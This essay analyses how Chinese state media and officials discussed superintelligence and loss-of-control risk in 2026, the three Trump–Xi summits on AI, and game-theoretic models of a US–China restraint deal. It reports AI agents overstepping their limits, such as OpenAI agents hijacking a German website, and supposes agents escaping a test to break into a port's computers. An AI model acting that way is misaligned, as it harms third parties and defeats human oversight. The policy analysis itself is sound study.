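The Party had allowed a far more direct discussion of superintelligence well before *Qiushi*'s article. On 9 January 2026, the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences by Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators. An open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence prompted the interview.

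Zeng sees AGI as a broadly useful tool, but superintelligence as more like a living thing. In the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says people hope it will be "super-altruistic" and asks what would happen if it were "super-malevolent". Even small differences between its goals and human values could become catastrophic, because it would be so capable of pursuing those goals.

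Companies now train their models partly on human ratings of the models' answers. Zeng expects this to fail for a superintelligence, presumably because people can't reliably judge what they don't understand. He would like such a system to develop its own empathy and moral intuition instead of merely obeying rules. He admits this is an ideal, and in the meantime thinks it is "better to slow down a bit" than to put society in irreversible danger.

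In January the Party's main newspaper printed an argument for slowing down, eight months before the heads of the big American labs made theirs. The interview shows that such an argument can be published in China, but not that the leadership accepts it. An interview with a scientist has much less authority than an editorial, *China Daily* added that the views weren't necessarily its own, and Zeng has a long record of warning about AI. At a forum in Beijing in July, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

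During the summer and autumn they heard a good deal more:

- In August, viewers in Shanghai could watch Xue Lan of Tsinghua University discuss recursive self-improvement. As 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026) summarizes the programme, he suggested technical red lines that AI must not cross, and compared them to the rules against spreading nuclear weapons.
- On 10 September the *Global Times* relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, which appears in Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.
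- On 27 September the state broadcaster CCTV explained the OpenAI incident in 央视新闻's *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). Zeng told viewers that the agents had meant no harm but had used unacceptable means, and called this the real risk of AI.
- In October a Shanghai news site interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a French AI safety campaigner. The headline of 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) asks what people should do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity.

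Most of these warnings came from foreigners or were about American companies. Chinese editors may have found it easier to print frightening stories about OpenAI than about DeepSeek. But Miailhe pointed out that China's own AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September, lists loss of control among the risks. This is useful evidence because the framework is meant to guide Chinese companies, which have little use for rhetoric aimed at foreigners.

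### Why Chinese commentators distrusted the call to slow down

Chinese state media accepted the danger more readily than they accepted American calls to slow AI down. Asked about those calls on 21 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global governance of AI. The *Global Times* then collected Chinese experts' views in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reposted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

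Those experts thought American company heads and officials were only pretending to disagree. In their view, the companies wanted to slow China down, the officials wanted to stay ahead of it, and both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, didn't expect any company to hold back: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies that had spent huge sums without gaining a decisive lead.

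They had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had called for a slowdown along with stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against Chinese labs that train their models on the outputs of American ones. If China agreed to slow down and the United States tightened the controls, China would fall further behind. But this doesn't make the safety argument false, and Li gave no evidence that Amodei had invented his fears. The experts whom the *Global Times* quoted work mainly on trade and telecoms, so their comments are weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think.

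Some researchers also had doubts. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek's models, published a widely shared blog post. In the post, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He fears that a few companies will control the best systems while everyone else gets weak ones, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to be in charge of the most advanced AI. He says he keeps working because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped.

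Liu takes both the speed of AI and its dangers seriously, but concludes that the best models should be open and cheap for everyone. Thompson often hears a similar argument in the United States, that Americans would have to slow down to keep AI under human control but can't because China won't. Each side uses the other's expected behaviour as a reason to continue. This distrust could persist even if both governments came to fear loss of control equally.

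### Danger without a date

None of this shows that Beijing expects AGI or superintelligence soon. Xi said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", and Qing Yuan wrote of signs in existing models, but neither gave any dates. In August a provincial Party journal asked scholars to answer the questions Xi had posed in Shanghai. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, Tang Shiqi (2026), a dean at Peking University, replied that AI had already overtaken the best human minds at logical reasoning. He left open whether it would ever match their intuition, creativity and moral sense.

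Officials with very different forecasts can give the same warning. Suppose one official thinks there is a 90% chance that people will lose control of AI by 2030, and another thinks there is a 5% chance by 2100. Both could honestly write that AI "may" threaten human survival, because even a 5% chance of human extinction is worth a warning. But the first would want to limit the largest training runs almost immediately, while the second would be more likely to keep building AI and fund research, monitoring and an emergency plan.

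Xi and Qing Yuan recommend what the second official would. They may privately agree with the first but think it pointless for China to stop alone. If so, they would probably push Washington for limits on frontier training, but Qing Yuan proposed starting with the weather.

Beijing has changed how it talks about the dangers of AI. In 2023 the Politburo mentioned unspecified risks, and by late 2026 its theory journal had named a way that AI could kill everyone. This brought Chinese official language closer to that of American lab heads and safety researchers than to that of the White House, where Trump's strongest phrase had been "too super". There is little sign yet that this change in language has led Beijing to give up anything.

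### Whom the warnings were for

Chen was writing mostly for the officials and companies that regulate or run the Chinese internet, and he told them to treat AI as a threat to Party rule. Naming two American models would also have shown Washington that he was watching, but he didn't need to publish in a journal on internet regulation to do that.

Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks Xi was mainly courting developing countries, and his promises support her view. He offered them 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and said that 30 countries would get a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi wants China to host the world's AI institutions, so he has to sound as though he takes the world's worries about AI seriously.

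That reason alone does not explain his words on loss of control, however, because he raised similar concerns at a Politburo session in January and a national science conference in July, where foreigners were not the main audience. His concern is therefore probably sincere, even if he has learned to use it diplomatically. He later made the point about human control to Trump as well.

*Qiushi*'s article was mainly for Party officials, who are the journal's main readers. Its publication three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen is weak evidence that it was a message to Washington, because *Qiushi* comes out on fixed dates twice a month and its website repeated the warning after the meeting. Qing Yuan also spends far more of the article on the developing world, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture capital for AI. Qing Yuan uses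 the threat to human survival to argue that no single country can manage AI's risks, and that the United Nations and the new body in Shanghai should therefore have a larger role. The article alludes to the United States mainly as one of the unnamed countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs, which would be an odd way to seek its help in preventing extinction.

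## What the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 show

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Agreements between them might show that they had come to hold similar beliefs about AI, or only that both wanted calmer relations and found AI a convenient subject to agree on. Looking at what each agreement required, and whether both governments described it the same way, helps distinguish these explanations.

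### What Biden and Xi had agreed

Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs described the result as "very limited consensus". China's Foreign Ministry called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" (Zhang, 2024), stock diplomatic wording that suggests there was little to announce.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

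In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was easy to agree on, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and a government can oppose the idea without expecting AGI.

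The talks lapsed when Trump took office. A member of the outgoing team recalled urging Trump's people to continue them but finding their view "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

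### Beijing, 14–15 May

Anthropic's Mythos model brought them back. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that its release alarmed both governments, and that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump flew to Beijing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor explains that Beijing worried American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. This fear is about American control of AI, and it would make sense even if AI stopped improving.

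Trump left without a signed agreement on AI. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Chinese officials had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Briefs' *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026). It isn't clear which guardrails he meant, since the two countries had only the Lima statement.

At the first summit, the leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a press briefing on 19 May (Lia Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

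The White House adopted one of Xi's phrases, describing the relationship in its fact sheet as one of "constructive strategic stability". The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Xi was setting the terms. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* says the two governments don't mean the same thing by strategic stability. It adds that the new Board of Trade appears to leave out AI and advanced chips, where the disagreements are hardest.

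### Washington, 23–25 September

By the time Xi visited the White House, AI agents had caused several alarming incidents. In one that spring, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In talks before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. They also wanted to discuss the prospect of a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos, and their complaint that Chinese labs were training models on the outputs of American ones.

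At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone".

Such a channel could be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see a skilled intrusion coming from the United States and can't tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. If Washington calls within the hour, explains what happened and helps the port shut the agents out, Beijing has less reason to retaliate. One of the Chinese experts quoted by aisafetychina supported talks, warning that either country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow agreements on risks that both countries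 clearly share.

But the governments left out most of what would make the channel work. The White House's fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, so nobody outside government knows whether the hijacked German website would have qualified. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government that gave a warning would also be admitting to a rival that a model had gone wrong, perhaps before the company had told its customers.

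In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended copying an arrangement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They found that US–China dialogues of this kind can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The September agreement set a November deadline for one more meeting.

The Americans also tried to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

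### Who agreed to say "super intelligence"

The two governments' accounts of the September agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated a common text. The White House wrote that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's State Council used the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council "in" November.

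The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), does not mention a new name. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that when reporters asked, China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects" Trump's term and "attaches importance" to it. The ministry politely avoided both contradicting Trump and adopting his term.

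Two months later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Trump talked about "super intelligence" at the Shenzhen meeting and Xi talked about "artificial intelligence". If Xi did agree to the new name, Xinhua was not yet using it when reporting his remarks.

According to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, the leaders agreed that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The White House's statements on AI, as quoted in the press, did not include this. The principle is convenient for China, which the United States guards against mainly through export controls.

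### Shenzhen, 19 November

Nine days before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests would go further than a hotline, because each side would learn something about what the other considers dangerous. But Bessent warned that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge".

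Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Korea Times had understood the promised November exchange on AI to mean this meeting. If that is right, they had to discuss AI in the same hour as trade, Iran and Taiwan.

Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article gives no details of what the guardrails would require. Trump also said that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence and had discussed it, but hadn't gone into a definition. Since Trump uses the word for all AI, they may have talked about machines far more capable than people or about chatbots.

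Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). That commitment goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much weaker rule.

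Some warships have guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person to approve each shot. A rule about *any* military decision would seem to forbid this, while a rule about *major* actions wouldn't. The word "involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer chooses the target and the moment, or that the officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a machine.

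Only the American side reported this agreement. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI or guardrails. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a line he had used in Shanghai in July.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
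|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI" | Agreed, for "AI" |
| The name "super intelligence" (September) | Both leaders agreed to use it | Absent from the announcement; the Foreign Ministry "respects" the US term |
| Not guarding against each other (September) | Absent from the reported statements on AI | The leaders endorsed it |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Absent from the readout |
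| AI under human control (November) | Bessent wanted "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi called for it |

China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, since a readout can leave out something that happened. But the silence is odd, because Xi has spent much of the year promoting human control of AI, and a promise from Trump to keep people in charge of military AI would have been a diplomatic success worth advertising. Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed on a general principle in conversation and Bessent made it sound firmer than it was. The Chinese armed forces may also have wanted to avoid a public commitment, since Xi had told them in July to make more use of unmanned systems.

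The details were still missing at the end of November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the summit that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

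### Chips and global rules

In Shenzhen, Trump still warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This doesn't contradict the agreements with Xi, because a president can dislike global rules and still want a phone line to Beijing. But it suggests that Trump saw the "minimum guardrails" as very limited.

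The chip controls are stronger evidence. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they couldn't legally buy. The administration risked annoying Xi to protect the American lead. But it was also under pressure over allegations of Chinese spying that involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just resigned. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegations a smear.

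China's response to the H200, which the administration still allowed Nvidia to sell there, may be the best evidence from the summits of what Beijing expects from AGI. In May, Beijing still hadn't approved any purchases, Briefs reported. In November Bessent described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to develop its own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. If Beijing expected AGI within two or three years and thought it would be decisive, it would have a strong reason to let its AI companies, which are short of chips, buy every H200 they could. It seems to have put self-reliance first, which makes more sense if it expects the competition to last for decades.

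There are other explanations. Chinese officials may fear that Washington would cut off supplies once their companies depended on them, or that the chips could be secretly tracked or disabled. Bessent also had a reason to play down the sales, since critics were attacking them. Still, giving up scarce computing power is a sacrifice, and neither leader made a comparable one in the AI agreements.

### Shared beliefs or a wish for calm

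There is a good case that the agreements were mainly about stable relations. Economic and trade officials prepared the September deal, whereas the White House's national security staff and the State Department had led the American side in Geneva. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Trump lists "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation after farm products and energy, and Xi mentions AI after drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the phrase Washington had borrowed in May.

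A wish for calm doesn't explain the timing, though. Trump and Xi already wanted calm when they met in South Korea in October 2025, but official AI talks did not resume until after Mythos appeared the following spring. Something about AI itself must have changed their minds. Most likely, both governments had seen what existing models could do to computer networks, and by September they had also seen agents cause trouble on their own. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) similarly says that Brookings' unofficial talks with Chinese experts lasted because of mutual interest, not mutual trust.

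The leaders seem to share a limited belief about the danger of AI, which is that it could cause a serious incident and the other side might misread the incident. Biden's officials thought AI risk was worth discussing with Beijing in 2024. Trump's team dropped the subject and then came back to it, so much of the apparent convergence in 2026 only closed a gap that had opened the year before. The broader American promise on military AI would be new if Beijing confirmed it.

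The summits provide even less evidence about the other beliefs. Neither government reported any discussion of when AGI might arrive. After Shenzhen, Bessent still insisted that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi could both call superintelligence fascinating while having entirely different ideas of what it was, so it is unclear whether they agree on how much AGI would matter.

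## What converging expectations would do to a restraint deal

A restraint deal would limit how capable AI can become, which the guardrails that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 don't do. Both governments would have to give something up for it. If Washington and Beijing came to hold the same beliefs about AGI, a deal could become harder to reach, depending on which beliefs they shared.

### Is a doubting China easier to deal with?

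If China's leaders doubt that AGI will arrive soon, they can readily promise not to build it, because they would be giving up little. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Chinese companies deploying "good enough" AI on a large scale while Washington and Silicon Valley spend heavily on pursuing AGI. A ceiling a little above today's best models would leave China with most of what it wants from AI. On this view, convergence removes the opportunity for an easy deal, because once Xi believes that AGI is near and decisive, he will want it and will demand much more for giving it up.

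Chinese doubt may also make war less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival to stop it from being first. The same complacency makes them underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

The opposite argument is that convergence creates an opportunity, because the two states will accept the burdens of a real limit only if both take AGI seriously. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier AI in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies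 could train models only in audited facilities. A government that thinks AGI is fifty years away is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent it.

The journalist John Rapley, in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), gives some support to this second view. Just before the September summit, he reported that Beijing was happy for the Americans to slow their own AI but didn't intend to slow China's. Self-improving AI that escapes human direction did not yet look imminent in China, so its leaders could treat the danger as an American problem. Rapley quotes no official, but his account fits how Chinese commentators received the American calls for a slowdown.

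The argument that doubt about AGI makes limits easier to accept holds for promises that nobody checks. It is weaker for inspections, because the chips that train frontier models also run chatbots and factory software, which China cares about a great deal. The argument that belief in AGI makes limits possible is also incomplete, because a government that takes AGI very seriously may conclude that it should build it first.

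### A simple model

A formula can show how these beliefs interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let N be how much better off a state expects to be under a mutual limit than in a race:

N = p[rD − (1−r)(qG − (1−q)L)] − k

- p is the chance that AGI would arrive during the years the deal covers.
- r is the chance that racing ends in disaster, and D is the cost of that disaster.
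- q is the state's own chance of winning the race, G is what it gains by winning, and L is what it loses if the other side wins.
- k is the cost of complying with the deal, including inspections.

rD is the disaster that the limit avoids. The rest of the square bracket is what the state expects to gain or lose from the race if there is no disaster. A limit takes that away, which hurts a likely winner and helps a likely loser. All of this is multiplied by p because a limit on AGI changes nothing if AGI wasn't coming. The state bears k whether or not AGI is coming.

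Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing costs 100, disaster costs 300 and compliance costs 5. Suppose also that the United States thinks AGI is 60% likely during the deal, puts the risk of disaster at 10% and gives itself an 80% chance of winning. The disaster term is 0.1 × 300 = 30 and the expected prize is 0.9 × (80 − 20) = 54, so the bracket is 30 − 54 = −24. N is then 0.6 × (−24) − 5 = −19.4, which means the United States would rather race.

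| Case | US beliefs | Chinese beliefs | N for the US | N for China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. China doubts AGI | p 0.6, r 0.1, q 0.8 | p 0.1, r 0.1, q 0.2 | −19.4 | 3.4 | No deal |
| 2. China expects AGI too | p 0.6, r 0.1, q 0.8 | p 0.6, r 0.1, q 0.2 | −19.4 | 45.4 | Possible if China compensates the US |
| 3. China also expects to win | p 0.6, r 0.1, q 0.8 | p 0.6, r 0.1, q 0.6 | −19.4 | 2.2 | No deal, whatever the compensation |
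| 4. Both fear disaster more | p 0.6, r 0.3, q 0.8 | p 0.6, r 0.3, q 0.6 | 23.8 | 40.6 | Both gain without compensation |

A China that doubts AGI would sign a restraint deal, consistent with the argument that a country will readily promise to give up what it doesn't expect to get. But the United States would refuse because it would lose 19.4, and China's gain of 3.4 is far too small to make up for that. The argument is mainly about persuading China, although the United States would be harder to persuade.

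When China comes to expect AGI as soon as the United States does, its gain from a limit rises to 45.4, because it now expects to lose an important race. It could offer the United States concessions worth more than 19.4, perhaps on trade or rare earth supplies, and still be better off.

This compensation would go from China to the United States, but people in Washington usually discuss compensating China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips. It also says the Chinese officials at the 2024 Geneva talks wanted export controls lifted. Compensating China would make sense if the United States feared disaster much more than China did. But chips are an awkward form of compensation, since they would improve China's chances of winning if the deal collapsed.

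If China also comes to believe it will probably win, its gain falls to 2.2 and no bargain is possible. With these numbers, compensation can no longer secure a deal once China puts its own chance of winning above about 44%. If both sides instead put the risk of disaster at 30%, each prefers a limit even though it still expects to win.

Agreement about when AGI will arrive therefore does little to determine whether the US and China would accept a restraint deal. That depends on how dangerous each thinks AGI is and who it expects to win the race. A nearer date raises the stakes but doesn't change whether a state expects to gain or lose from racing. A government that expects to gain will oppose a limit more strongly if it thinks AGI is close.

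*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among experts. People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world largely agree about the speed of progress with people who think it will cause human extinction. They disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence. Two governments would probably race if both expected to control it, but would have strong reason to stop if both expected extinction.

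The two sides don't need to agree about the risk of disaster either, as long as at least one of them thinks it is high enough. Agreeing on a low estimate doesn't help, as in the first three cases, where both put the risk at 10%. If both expected to win but only China raised its estimate to 30%, China would gain 40.6 from a limit, more than enough to compensate the United States. If only the United States raised its estimate to 30%, it would gain 23.8 and China would still gain 2.2. An American government that gave itself an 80% chance of winning would want a limit for its own sake once it put the risk at about 19%.

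### Whether a limit takes away the prize

These results depend on the assumption that a limit removes the prize for as long as it lasts. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead assume that if both states pause, one still wins, but safely, and the winner is probably the state that was ahead. Racing in their model carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The leader can therefore accept a pause, while the country behind is tempted to keep going and overtake it.

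Their formulas show how much this matters when the winner takes everything and a lead usually turns into victory. Two evenly matched states would each keep to a mutual pause if losing control of superintelligence were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state with an 80% chance of winning would keep to it with almost no fear of losing control, but its rival would need to think losing control about 3.1 times as bad as winning is good.

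The illustration above changes in the same way if the race resumes after the limit with the same odds and no risk of disaster. The United States would then gain 16.6 from a deal. China would lose 2.6 if it doubted AGI but gain 9.4 if it expected AGI as soon as the Americans did, so its doubt would be the obstacle to a deal and convergence on timing would remove it.

A short pause that preserved the American lead would be easier to agree on if China came to expect AGI, while an open-ended ban would depend more on fear and on who expects to win. Plan A's five-year pause falls somewhere between the two. American leaders would have good reason to doubt that their lead would last five years, so they would probably feel they were giving up much of what they hoped to win.

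Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, which would make convergence on timing bad for a restraint deal. Their formula is better evidence that confidence about who will win encourages racing. It assumes that someone always builds superintelligence, and the quantity they call technological uncertainty controls how reliably a lead turns into victory. Doubling that quantity lowers the level of fear that evenly matched states need for restraint from 1.6 to about 0.8.

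### When both sides expect to win

Political scientists use the term "mutual optimism" when both sides expect to win. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why it can prevent a bargain that would leave both sides better off. Fearon asked why states fight when war is expensive and they could agree in advance on roughly the division it would produce.

He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each, and the winner takes the whole sum. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better than fighting, so there are many possible bargains. But if each is certain it would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and $100 can't be divided so that both get at least $80.

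Two states can both be somewhat optimistic and still reach a deal. If each puts its chances of winning at 60%, each needs only $40, so they can still agree. In Fearon's example, no bargain is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140%. In the AI illustration the limit is about 124%, well below the total of an American estimate of 80% and a Chinese estimate of 60%.

Fearon gives three reasons why both sides might expect to win. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because the situation is so complicated, or each side may know things the other doesn't. Only the last counts as fully rational. Even then, the two sides could compare what they know, and a state that learned it was weaker could settle. States often don't share what they know, because a weak state wants to look strong and a strong one may want to hide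 how it would win.

Talking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it wouldn't tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected some "blustering" and discounted the warning, which Russia would also have given if it had been bluffing. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to nearly 150%, since Russian leaders were almost certain of victory and Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once.

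This kind of disagreement could easily arise over AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Companies keep their best models private for a time, and publishing a model to prove its quality also helps the other side catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts China eight months behind but reports that Beijing thinks it can close the gap. Bessent estimated the gap at three to six months.

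Sharing secrets would not remove all of this optimism. Americans tend to bet on computing power and many Chinese scientists on robots, so the two sides could agree on every fact about each other's laboratories and still both expect to win.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, proposed waiting until an American victory was clear before offering China a deal. Amadori and colleagues quote his reasoning that the Chinese would "know they won't win". The illustration supports him, because when one side is certain to win and the other knows it, their estimates of their own chances add up to 100% and a bargain is possible again.

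But China would have to trust the winner to keep its word. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't make binding promises about what they will do once they are stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers this the greater danger as superintelligence approaches. Aschenbrenner would offer China a guarantee of non-interference, but China would have no way to enforce it against an American superintelligence, so it would have a reason to act before the American victory became clear. A bargain is easier to enforce while the two countries are close in AI capability, but that is also when each can most easily believe it will win.

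### The case against racing, and the replies

Researchers who want governments to cooperate usually argue that racing is bad even for the winner. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most detailed version of this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They first grant what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI could come soon and would let its owner dominate everyone else, and then change the payoffs one at a time. Each number in the table is one country's payoff, and only the order of the numbers matters.

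| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In this case, a country does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race.

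Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is dangerous for several reasons. Even AI that does exactly what its owners want could lead to tyranny or a preventive war. New laws and institutions take time, and better AI can't speed up a legislature much. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. They also think winning is worth less than it seems, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres and a small lead may not be enough for domination.

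The table shows that their argument about danger doesn't change the game by itself. Racing is still the better choice in the second row, partly because they lower the payoff only when both countries race. A country that raced alone could also lose control of what it built, so the payoff for racing alone should fall too. Correcting this would strengthen their case.

Both countries also have the same payoffs in the tables, which assumes that the two governments already see the situation the same way. So the tables can't show what happens when one government doubts AGI, or when both expect to win.

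Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung developed the argument further in October 2026. They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war that turns nuclear, or lose control of superintelligence. They don't think China is racing yet, and they doubt that the United States is racing consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They worry most that American talk of a race will persuade China to join one.

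Convergence would be worst for a restraint deal if China adopted the American view of how much AGI matters without becoming more afraid of it. China would then put its resources into winning, and a deal would become less likely even though the two countries had become more alike.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even without a deal. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have been bad for both. The same reasoning applies to AI that escapes control. Sharing would weaken the case for limits somewhat, since a state that thinks racing has become safer has less to gain from stopping. It's still a good idea because it serves the purpose of a restraint deal, which is to reduce the danger.

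Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a lead makes safety easier, because a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time making its AI safe. Gan's model gives this some support. In one scenario, China is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from American ideas. If the United States stopped, China would run out of American ideas to use as it caught up, so it would need 12 months to draw level instead of six. These figures aren't measurements, but they suggest that a leader could pause for some months and stay ahead even without an agreement.

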